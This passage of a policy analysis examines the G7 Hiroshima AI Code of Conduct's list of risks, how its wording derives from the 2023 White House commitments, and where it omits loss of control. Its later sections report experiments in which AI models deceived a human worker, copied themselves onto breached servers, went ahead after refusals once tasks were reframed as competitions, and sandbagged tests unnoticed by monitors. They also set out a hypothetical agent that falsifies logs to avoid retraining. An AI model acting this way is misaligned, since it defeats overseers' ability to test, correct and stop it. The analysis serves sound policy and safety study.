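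One edit restored American wording. The White House had told companies that watermark data "need not include any identifying user information". The October draft was stricter, asking for an identifier "without including user information", but the final text returned to "need not include". A company that recorded who had made an image would have conflicted with the draft, but not with the American commitments or the final principles. The Americans may not have been behind the edit, but the July text was evidently still influencing the negotiations in their last weeks.

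### The consultation and what respondents raised

The G7 members agreed on the text for public comment at an informal meeting in Kyoto on 9 October, according to a timeline from the Cabinet Office of Japan. The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum was also meeting there, and its program that day included a public session on AI with Prime Minister Kishida and executives from Google and Meta. The session's official summary, *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023), records support for the Hiroshima process and concern that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Participants recommended open-source language models as a remedy and suggested that the G7 guidelines address the trade-off between security and openness. The summary does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

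The European Commission opened its survey four days later and closed it after a week. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Commission asked respondents to comment on each principle and to say which organizations the principles should cover, how to monitor compliance and whether any principles were missing. Respondents could use the last question to raise weapons or self-replication. The answers were to inform the EU's position in the remaining negotiations, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*.

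The Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the answers, but at least three organizations published their own responses or recommendations. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, came closest to severe risks. Writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak proposed two additional principles:

- Developers should not build or deploy systems that facilitate terrorism, enable criminal misuse or pose substantial risks to safety and security. The G7 had this in its preamble, and Shrishak wanted it to be a principle.
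- Developers should withdraw a system from the market if they cannot reduce its risks or keep it safe and secure.

Shrishak also wanted companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents, so that others could learn from them before anyone was hurt. All three proposals would help against catastrophic risks, but none specifies a weapon or a dangerous ability. The G7 adopted none of them in the final principles, and the passage on terrorism stayed in the preamble.

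The other two responses raised different problems. In Davies's *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, the campaign group Connected by Data asked for the involvement of communities that AI affects, mandatory disclosure of incidents after deployment and stronger duties to inform users. The group had no space to comment on four of the principles, including the one on harmful model capabilities. Malgieri and Kamath list four recommendations from their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, which wanted the G7 to concentrate on high-risk uses such as financial advice and decisions by judges or public authorities.

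Three published responses cannot show what all the respondents thought, and organizations concerned about catastrophic risk may have answered without publishing. But these three gave the G7 no reason to add weapons or self-replication to its texts. The European Commission said that the survey had informed the principles, but did not say this of the Code's examples of risks, which respondents had not seen.

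### What the people involved said about the drafting

American officials claimed credit soon after the Code was published. In *Statement for the Record*, his prepared testimony of 15 November, Fick (2023) told the Senate committee that the Code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments". He went further in a written answer in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee record, describing the Code's eleven principles as "directly inspired by" those commitments. The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) makes the same claim. An excerpt in *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* states that the United States "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the Hiroshima process.

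Fick had reason to emphasize American influence, since senators had asked him how the United States was leading. His prepared statement credited "strong U.S. engagement" for the Code, which he changed to "strong U.S. leadership and engagement" when he spoke. The shared wording still supports his main point, as eight of the eleven principles have direct counterparts among the commitments. But "directly inspired" is too broad for the full set, because the other three have no such counterparts.

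In his written answer, he praised the Code as a common approach among leading democracies, which the G7 had released before the British summit and before the EU adopted its AI Act. He did not mention weapons or self-replication there. During the hearing, however, he defined safety as ensuring that models "do not return the most dangerous results", so severe misuse was part of how he understood the commitments. But the United States also wanted its approach to become the international one, and would have had that reason to promote the text even if the test list had covered only bias.

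On the day the G7 published the Code, Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* also described it as building on commitments "like those made at the White House in July" and extending them beyond the United States. As one of the seven companies that signed those commitments, Inflection could recognize the text, but it also stood to gain from having one set of rules across several countries. Its statement reproduces the headings of all eleven actions and welcomes safety evaluations before and after launch, but it does not mention the test list.

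The European and Japanese accounts contain less about the origin of the wording. The European Commission described the principles as joint work by the EU and the other G7 members, and as the basis for the Code. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), citing German government circles, reported that agreement on the Code came while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting Washington and New York. That is consistent with the United States being a central party to the talks, but the article does not identify which passages were still in dispute.

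### Who brought the frontier concerns into the Code

The shared phrases show that the G7 drafters worked from the White House commitments. The Code's list of tests is also too similar to the American one to have been written independently, and both include an unusual item on models that copy themselves. American negotiators most likely proposed the list, since they had the text and had publicly promised to spread it.

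But the White House had published the commitments in July, so any delegation could have copied from them. The British government was preparing a summit on frontier AI and had its own reasons to want such risks in the Code. The October draft's reference to harmful model capabilities is another reason for caution, because the American text has no equivalent. At least one participant in the drafting had either thought about dangerous abilities independently of the White House list or adapted the idea to training data.

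There is even less evidence about objections. Deutsch and Nardelli reported a dispute about monitoring and none about severe risks, but the draft they described consisted of the general guidelines. If it resembled the version published a week later, it contained no list of risks such as weapons or self-replication to dispute. Governments could have argued about the list when they turned to the Code, or accepted it quickly because the leading American companies had already agreed to something similar.

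Yoichi Iida of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications is best placed to know how the American commitments became G7 text. He chaired the working group, according to a profile from the conference Asia Tech x Singapore. Iida briefed Japanese experts on the Hiroshima process on 30 October, the day the G7 published both texts. The ministry's minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第25回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第21回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2023), record the briefing and a discussion after it, but not what anyone said.

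## The risk list in the Code of Conduct, item by item

The Code of Conduct lists seven test areas. The G7 reworded all five from the White House commitments and added two.

### The American and G7 lists compared

| White House commitments, July 2023 | Code of Conduct, October 2023 | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Added nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors |
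| Cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities | Added "offensive"; "aid" became "enable" |
| Effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Risks to health or safety, including the same effects | Added interference with critical infrastructure |
| Models copying themselves | Models copying themselves or training other models | Added training other models |
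| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Risks to society, individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of the law | Added breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| No equivalent | Threats to democratic values and human rights | New item, covering disinformation and, again, privacy |
| No equivalent | A chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city | New item |

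The G7 drafters copied the severe items and added disinformation for the governments that cared about it. They also added nuclear risks, critical infrastructure, models that train other models and the chain reaction, none of which appears on the American list or in the accounts of what G7 governments answered that summer. At least one participant in the talks evidently wanted the severe part of the list to cover more.

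The text also shows signs of haste. The weapons item drops the comma from the American phrase "design, acquisition", leaving "design acquisition". After the list, the G7 refers to "organizations making these commitments", adapting a phrase the White House had used for seven companies that had made commitments. The Code, by contrast, was only guidance, and VentureBeat reported that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was still calling on developers to sign it on the day it came out.

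### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Both lists describe this risk as AI lowering "barriers to entry". Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain an organism, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. Scientific papers cover parts of this work, but they are written for readers with laboratory training, and a beginner whose culture dies has no expert to ask. A model could fill that role by explaining a paper in plain language, suggesting why a step failed and answering follow-up questions. It could not supply the equipment or the practical skill, so some barriers would remain.

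By mentioning non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, the G7 indicates who would gain most from AI help with weapons. A government with a weapons program already employs specialists, who would learn little from a chatbot. The phrase gives developers a reason to test their systems with people who have limited training as well as with experts. The wording "including for non-state actors" still covers states.

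Adding nuclear risks may only have completed the standard official category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It probably makes little practical difference, because the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. That takes an industrial plant or a theft, and advice from a model does not make either much easier.

The best recent evidence is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers that added safeguards in 2025 could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help in making a weapon. This is a weaker result than a demonstration that a novice can make one with a model's help. But nobody could responsibly run the full experiment, so developers will usually have to decide on evidence of this kind.

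### Offensive cyber capabilities

The G7 followed the White House in naming three stages of a cyberattack: finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and using that code against a real target. A model could help at any stage. It could also do the work far more often than a person can, so that attackers have reason to target small organizations that were never worth a skilled person's time.

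Defenders also have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so both lists include a caution that these capabilities can have defensive uses. The G7 added the word *offensive*, which makes the caution awkward because the item now concerns offensive capabilities that can also be defensive. The drafters may have wanted to reassure companies that sell ordinary security tools. However, the change gives testers little guidance, because a model that is good at finding flaws gets the same score whoever uses it later.

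The change from "aid" to "enable" is even smaller. Strictly, "enable" is narrower because it excludes help to an attacker who would have succeeded anyway. But both texts use "such as" to introduce the phrase as an example, so a developer could not use the new verb to exclude lesser help.

Bengio and colleagues' evidence from 2026 covers both defensive and offensive uses. The AI agent in the competition did work that defenders would welcome, and attackers were using AI in actual operations. Companies therefore have much less excuse for treating this risk as hypothetical than they had in October 2023.

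### Health, safety and critical infrastructure

The White House had asked companies to examine what happens when a model can use tools, meaning other programs or devices that it operates. A model connected to a pump, for example, can switch it off rather than only give bad advice about it. The G7 put this under a new heading, "Risks to health and/or Safety", and added interference with critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. EU product law routinely pairs health with safety, so the heading may be a European contribution.

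If an operator connected a model to its control system, the model might act on a faulty sensor reading and cut off a district's water. An attacker might also use a model to break into the operator's network and cut off the water deliberately. The G7 included both cases, since tests under Action 1 are meant to identify risks "whether accidental or intentional".

The findings on AI-assisted cyberattacks are relevant to the deliberate case, because someone who attacks a power company over the internet usually has to get through its office computers first. The attacker then needs to know how that particular plant works to reach the machinery. Evidence of AI-assisted break-ins is therefore a reason to test for this risk, but it does not show that AI has already helped anyone cause a blackout.

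The accidental case is harder to test for. A developer can give a model control of a simulated water plant and watch what it does, but the developer cannot know before release which real plants customers will connect to the model, or what safety equipment those plants have.

### Training other models

The Code expanded the American item on models that copy themselves to include "training other models". A copy has the same abilities and faults as the original, so the developer's earlier test results still apply to it. Those results may not apply to a different model trained by the original, which could be more capable or have the same faults in a form that is harder to recognize.

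The G7 did not specify whether the model has to do this on its own initiative. Engineers routinely use existing models to write training examples for new ones, and on a literal reading, a developer should pay attention to that too.

### Bias, privacy and disinformation

The White House list had one item for everyday harms, "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The G7 extended this item to cover risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of laws such as those on privacy and data protection. It also added a separate item on threats to democratic values and human rights, with disinformation and harm to privacy as examples.

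These changes brought the list closer to the governments' answers to Japan's questionnaire. Privacy now appears twice, first as a legal matter and then as a matter of rights, perhaps because two delegations wanted it in different places and nobody removed the duplicate.

Intellectual property, which the governments ranked second, is not on the list. It could come under breaches of "applicable legal frameworks", and the G7 deals with it separately in Action 11.

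### The chain reaction

The last item concerns the risk that "a particular event" could start a chain reaction with considerable negative effects, which could extend to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". It is the only item in which the G7 indicates how large the harm might be. The G7 does not say what kind of event it means, and the item does not mention AI.

The origin of this item is unknown. It has no counterpart in the White House commitments or in the published drafts of the principles. The public could not ask about it because the October survey covered only the principles. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act uses the same words, but the Act came after the Code and so cannot be the source.

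"Domain activity" is not ordinary English, but it is close to the French *domaine d'activité*, meaning a field or sector, so a French speaker may have written it. That doesn't identify the drafter, because a French speaker could have worked for France, Canada or the European Commission, and many other people write awkward English under time pressure.

The idea resembles what financial regulators call systemic risk. *Systemic risk*, a legal dictionary entry by Frison-Roche, defines it as a threat to a whole sector that arises when one firm's failure sets off a domino effect. If one bank goes bankrupt, depositors elsewhere panic and withdraw their money, which brings down banks that had been sound. The G7 refers to "systemic risks" in the sentence directly after its list, which makes the connection more likely but doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from finance.

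A chain reaction might begin when an AI agent that manages part of an electricity grid disconnects a line by mistake. Other lines overload and shut down, the pumps that supply the city's water stop, and hospitals switch to generators with a day's fuel. Another might begin when many investment firms rely on the same model and all sell at once on its recommendation.

The model doesn't need any dangerous ability in either example, because the damage comes from what people have connected to it or from how many people rely on it. A developer that tests one model in a laboratory will see very little of this, and would need information from customers or a simulation of the wider system. The G7 suggests no method for the problem, although it asks developers to work with "relevant actors across sectors".

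### What it means to "devote attention" to a risk

In the sentence that introduces the list, organizations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The seven American companies had promised to give "significant attention" to the risks on their own list.

The G7's wording is weaker in two respects. It omits "significant", so any amount of attention might count, including a meeting at which staff decide that no test is necessary. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the developer judge how much is enough. That phrase has a sensible purpose, since a company that makes a music generator should not have to test it for nuclear expertise. The G7 also wants organizations to follow all eleven actions in a way "commensurate to the risks", so a company whose model is very good at biology could hardly claim that a brief look was appropriate, although the company would still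 be the one judging.

The American text was stronger but applied to fewer models. In late 2023, the developer of an updated version of an existing model, no more powerful overall than GPT-4, would have had nothing to do under the American list but would have been expected to give some attention to the risks on the G7 list.

The G7 also asks developers to implement "appropriate mitigation" for the risks they identify. In the text after the list, organizations commit to work with others to assess and adopt measures against these risks. A company that found a serious danger and did nothing about it would therefore be ignoring the Code, even if it had studied the danger carefully.

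Several things that one would expect in a regulation are still missing:

- The G7 does not rank the seven risks. It puts weapons first but does not call them more important than bias. The only sign of a priority is that measures should address "in particular systemic risks", and it does not define those.
- It sets no threshold. Testing should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but no result counts as a failure.
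- It includes no clear duty to stop. In the preamble, the G7 declares that organizations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety. It does not explain how to recognize a substantial risk or what to do with a model that already exists.
- It names no tester. External testing should be independent, but no institution has the job. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced plans for an AI Safety Institute four days earlier, according to Crouse (2023), in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*.

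Part of this vagueness was reasonable in 2023. The White House had described evaluating models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and nobody could have given a defensible number for how much biological help is too much. The G7 also intended the Code to serve while governments developed more detailed rules, and called it a "living document" that it would update. But the G7 could have written a rule that a company should delay release until it has dealt with a serious danger, since such a rule requires no number. More than a year later, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) still proposed that the G7 add a common vocabulary and robust risk-management frameworks to the Code.

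The clause has no legal force of its own, but CSIS thought a court could use it as evidence of good practice. In that case, it would help most against a developer that had never considered weapons. It would be much less useful against one that had tested for weapons risks, found a problem and released the model anyway, because that developer had plainly devoted attention to the risk. The dispute would then be about whether its safeguards were appropriate.

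### A worked example: a model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to release it in six weeks. The company gives biology students a planning exercise. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Experts mark the plans without knowing who wrote them. The students with the model get much further toward producing a dangerous organism, so the company has good reason to believe that the model gives real help toward a biological weapon.

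**Action 1, on testing and reducing risks.** The company has tested the model before release, as the G7 asks. It should have done so in a secure environment, and it should now document the result and use its training data records to trace where the knowledge came from. Then it should apply appropriate mitigation. It could train the model to refuse such questions, put a filter between the model and its users, retrain it without the relevant papers, admit only laboratories it has checked, or cancel the release. These options differ widely in cost and reliability, and the G7 offers no way to choose among them. The company should probably repeat the tests with the safeguards in place, since the G7 wants tests at "several checkpoints", but the text does not require a second test after a bad result.

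**Action 2, on problems after deployment.** If the company adds a filter and releases the model, it should watch for misuse and might pay outsiders who find ways around the filter. If someone finds one, the company should "take appropriate action", but the G7 does not specify whether that includes withdrawing the model. It also does not address developers who publish the weights and so cannot monitor every user or take the model back.

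Under **Action 3, on public reporting**, the company should publish a transparency report with details of its safety evaluations and red-teaming results. But a full account of the exercise could teach readers what the students learned. The White House had allowed for this by asking companies to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The G7 left out that limit and asked for "meaningful information". A careful company would publish the finding and describe its safeguards, but withhold the questions and answers. If the company canceled the release, it might publish nothing, because the G7 requests these reports only for "new significant releases".

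**Action 4**, on sharing information, fits the case best because the company has found a "dangerous" and "unintended" capability. The company should share the finding responsibly with other developers, whose models may have the same capability, and with the relevant public authorities "as appropriate". The G7 gives no deadline and does not identify the authorities. The company could tell its government before the release, months afterward, or not at all if it thought that appropriate.

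**Action 5, on risk management policies.** The G7 asks companies for published policies, clear accountability and trained staff, so engineers should already know whom to tell about a worrying test result. It does not ask that the policy state in advance which results would stop a release. A company without such a rule might have to decide shortly before a launch, under pressure from investors.

Under **Action 6**, on security, the company should restrict access to the model's weights, guard against disloyal employees and choose security appropriate to "the risks involved". Theft of the weights is now more dangerous, because a thief could run the model without the filter. On a fair reading, the company therefore needs stronger protection than before the exercise. The G7 does not specify what protection would be enough against, for example, a foreign intelligence service.

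A company that released the model with a filter and a company that cancelled the release could both fairly say that they had followed the six actions. A critic of the first company would do best to cite the preamble and argue that the release facilitates terrorism or poses a substantial risk. The company would answer that the filter had made the risk no longer substantial, and the Code does not appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

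### Did the G7 endorse fears of extinction?

Information Age called the list's items on self-replication and weapons a "tacit endorsement" of a controversial view in the technology world that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war or the climate crisis does. It considered the items on bias, disinformation and cyberattacks "fairly standard fare".

This reading has some support. The article pointed out that, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had examined whether the model could make long-term plans and gain power and resources. In some of the tests, OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 could set up an open-source language model on a new server, and whether it could help someone find and buy alternatives to dangerous chemicals. Many of the people who wanted such tests were worried about losing control of AI altogether. By putting self-replication into an official document, governments made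 that worry more respectable, whatever their reasons.

But asking for a test does not mean predicting its result. A drug company tests a new medicine for liver damage before patients take it because it does not know whether the medicine is harmful. To justify the test, the company only needs to believe that the harm is possible and serious enough to check for. The same reasoning applies to a model that might copy itself, and governments could accept it while thinking human extinction extremely unlikely.

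The text also counts against the extinction reading. The largest harm the list describes affects a city, a sector or a community. The weapons item sets no upper limit on harm, and a pandemic could kill people on every continent, but the drafters were writing about people misusing AI, not machines turning against humanity. In the accompanying statement, the G7 leaders wrote of protecting individuals, society, the rule of law and democratic values, and of "keeping humankind at the center". By that phrase they meant that AI should serve people, and they did not mention human survival.

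Information Age was therefore right that the list went beyond the usual concerns, but it overstated what the governments had accepted. They had agreed that mass-casualty misuse and self-copying models were plausible enough to test for, but had not committed to any view about extinction. Their agreement was a notable step for a process that had begun with disinformation and copyright.

Other coverage presented the Code as far more ordinary. Kyodo's report, carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2023), described both G7 texts as an effort to address privacy concerns and the risk of misuse. Wooden's *G7 thrashes out a code of conduct for AI* (2023) relayed a similar description from Reuters, which mentioned privacy concerns and security risks. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) opened with cybersecurity, watermarks and tests for "a range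 of potential risks".

Some reports left out the list completely. Crouse quoted the headings of all eleven actions, none of which mentions weapons or self-replication. VentureBeat summarized each action in a sentence or two and also omitted the seven risks. Its summary of Action 4 dropped the word "dangerous" from the G7's phrase "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities".

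## Self-replication is named, loss of control is not

The G7 asks developers, in the fourth item on the risk list, to consider risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". This is the most unusual item, because no ordinary product does this and it had harmed nobody by 2023. Researchers who feared that people might lose control of AI came up with the idea of testing for it. The test reached the G7 through the White House commitments, but the Code does not mention loss of control.

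### Where the test came from

Before releasing GPT-4 in early 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American research organization, to test for what researchers call power-seeking. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, explains that a capable system might try to stay in operation and acquire money and computers without being told to, because these help with almost any goal. ARC looked for one form of power-seeking, the ability to replicate and gather resources without human help.

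ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They also tested the model on separate tasks, such as tricking a particular person with a fake message, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its own traces.

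GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI acknowledged that this result was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. Each "copy" in the experiment was also only a small program that sent requests to GPT-4, whose weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped every copy by closing an account.

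In one of ARC's tasks, the model lied to a person. It needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal this. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC's tests therefore included a test for self-replication and produced an example of deception, but of the two, only self-replication is on the G7's list.

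Other researchers argued that year that developers should examine a model's behavior as well as its abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), published in May with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities, called for one set of tests for what a model can do and another for whether it tends to use its abilities for harm. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended assessing which dangerous capabilities a model has and how controllable it is. The OECD had received a similar proposal, for tests of "dangerous capabilities and alignment", around the time of its May roundtable. The severe items on the G7 list all concern capabilities.

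ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, went on to publish a fuller account of the ability. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". Adaptation means coping with new obstacles, such as a cloud provider closing the account. A model that could copy itself but not adapt would probably not get far, and the G7 item covers only the copying.

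### The steps, and how far models now get

To replicate on its own, a model would have to complete several steps:

- Obtain its weights. A model that runs on a company's servers normally has no access to them, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.
- Obtain computing power, by paying for it or by breaking into someone else's machine.
- Install the weights there, together with the software that runs them.
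- Keep the copy running when other people try to remove it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench around these steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep their access to the machine.

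The institute tested the steps separately and in simplified form, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model could replicate in 60% of attempts. In a real attempt, all the steps would have to work in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had to complete four steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Each model had to break into a server, install a model there and get that copy to answer requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Models the same companies released in 2025 reached 6% and 0%, respectively. These commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Qwen models copied themselves, and one that runs on a single data-center chip also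 reached 33%.

Leaving out refusals greatly raises the success rates of some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and counting these as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. But refusals are a weak defense, because the Qwen models often went ahead when the researchers presented the same task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a Qwen model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues note that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. However, every target had an easily exploited flaw and no defenses, and the researchers told the models where to find the flaw. In real life, a model would first have to find a vulnerable server with suitable chips, which the researchers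 consider the likely bottleneck. The experiment provides no evidence that a copy could survive attempts by the server's owner to remove it.

Anthropic then studied much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may soon be able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The spread would be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but nobody could stop it from one central point. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main experiment. The researchers planted a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, in a simulated network of eight machines. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight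 machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence, although Anthropic expected them to catch up by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's own software had launched the programs, the researchers had instructed them to spread, and the target machines needed no password. The missing password seriously limits Anthropic's result, but the models in Air and colleagues' tests had to break in. The objection that researchers gave instructions to spread applies to both experiments.

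There is less evidence on whether a model would copy itself without being told to. The UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the language models, given access to a computer cluster, tried to replicate under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent has deployed. If the agent responds by making copies elsewhere, it is using replication to get around a limit set by its operator, which is much closer to loss of control than copying on request.

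According to Air and colleagues, both OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped using self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The G7 item on self-replication has therefore lost support in company policy, while models have become much better at replicating themselves.

### Training other models

The G7 added "training other models" to the American wording without explaining the danger. One possible danger is that a model could reproduce by training a successor. It normally cannot read its own weights, but it could write the code and training data for a new model.

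*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies self-replication in tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers first ask whether a model can write out a recipe that trains an offspring to write out the same recipe. This simplest kind of model learns nothing else, so it is very far from a chatbot that rebuilds itself. A chatbot would have to teach its offspring everything it knows, and training a language model on its own output can ruin it.

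A more immediate concern is that AI companies use their models to build better ones. In June 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI systems might soon "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

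Writing code is only part of training a model, and engineers still direct and review the work. But if they gradually stopped understanding how each model shaped the next, they could lose control without any copy of a model escaping. The G7 does not advise companies on how to notice this happening.

### The missing words

The Code does not contain the phrase "loss of control" or the word "deception", and it does not refer to alignment with human intent. The word "control" appears only in other senses, such as security controls or an AI's capacity "to control physical systems". In Action 2, the G7 asks organizations to use AI systems "as intended", but this is a duty for the organization, not a test of whether the system does what people intend.

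A few passages could apply to loss of control without naming it. The "unintended capabilities" in Action 4 could include the ability to mislead testers. The G7 also encourages research on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, which might help expose hidden behavior in a model. The list of actions is "non-exhaustive", so a developer could test for loss of control and still follow the Code, but the Code does not call for such tests.

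The White House list also omitted loss of control, which probably explains much of why the G7 texts do. The G7 drafters may also have thought the subject too speculative, or not known what test to recommend. That summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* described evaluation methods as in the early stages of development. But the governments did not object to the subject in every setting, since two days later they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to issues of control.

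### The American order of the same day

On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published the Code, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains a definition of a "dual-use foundation model". It means a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gives three examples:

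- Making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- Enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
- Making possible the "evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or concealment.

The G7 list and the definition of dual-use foundation models in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both include weapons and cyberattacks, but only the order's definition includes evasion of human control. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, especially for these models. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capability.

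The wording does not specify who evades control. It could refer to a person who uses a model to hide something from a regulator. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, understood it to mean AI systems themselves. A footnote in NTIA's *Glossary* describes the risk that AI systems will evade control, "for instance through deception, obfuscation, or self-replication". The agency therefore regarded self-replication as one of several routes to loss of control.

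NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative", because it would probably require abilities and permissions that existing systems did not have. Three days after the order, CNAS (2023) published a comment by Paul Scharre, who considered all three examples somewhat speculative, although early signs of such abilities had appeared in the best models. If weapons, hacking and evasion were all speculative, uncertainty alone cannot explain why the G7 included the first two and left out evasion. The American government had suitable wording on the day of the order, but it is unclear whether its negotiators offered it to the other members.

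President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which has agencies use models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones need special attention. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. Control remains part of American policy, since Trump asked for "steerable, and controllable" systems in national security work in a memorandum issued three days after Executive Order 14409. But the definition that mentioned evasion of human control was in force for less than 15 months, while the G7 Code still stands.

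### Whether the list covers loss of control anyway

Leaving out "loss of control" arguably makes little practical difference. A model runs on somebody's computers, and the owner can switch them off. To avoid this, the model would have to run somewhere else, which the self-replication item covers. To do harm outside its own computer, it would need tools, which the G7 also included. Copying would be an especially important step for the largest models because, as Nolan explains, they need data centers, where developers can monitor them and shut them down. ARC's tests of GPT-4 also covered gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, so a developer that repeated them would test for a good part of what people mean by loss of control.

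The UK institute lists self-replication under loss of control, but it also lists sandbagging there, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model could sandbag without leaving its developer's servers.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software, and the engineers plan to retrain it because it keeps approving unsafe changes. The agent edits the logs to make its record look clean, and the engineers cancel the retraining. The engineers needed to know whether the agent would falsify logs to avoid retraining. A self-replication test would not show this, and a tool-use test would show only that the agent can edit logs, which the engineers already knew because it is part of the agent's job.

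Tests of ability work better for misuse than for loss of control. When a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon, the terrorist supplies the intention, so the developer mainly needs to know whether the model can help. But nobody asked the agent in the example to falsify anything. To detect that problem, the developer has to find out how the agent behaves when people try to correct it, and no item on the G7 list covers this.

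Deception could also make tests for the other items unreliable. If a model hid what it knew about pathogens, its developer would record a low weapons risk and might release it without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted, and cited evidence that they could do it subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unless prompted to. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its monitors might have missed some sandbagging.

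The omission of loss of control is a real gap, even though the self-replication item covers one of the most dangerous ways it could happen. The EU's later code of practice names loss of control as a separate risk.

### Which item would have applied in July 2026

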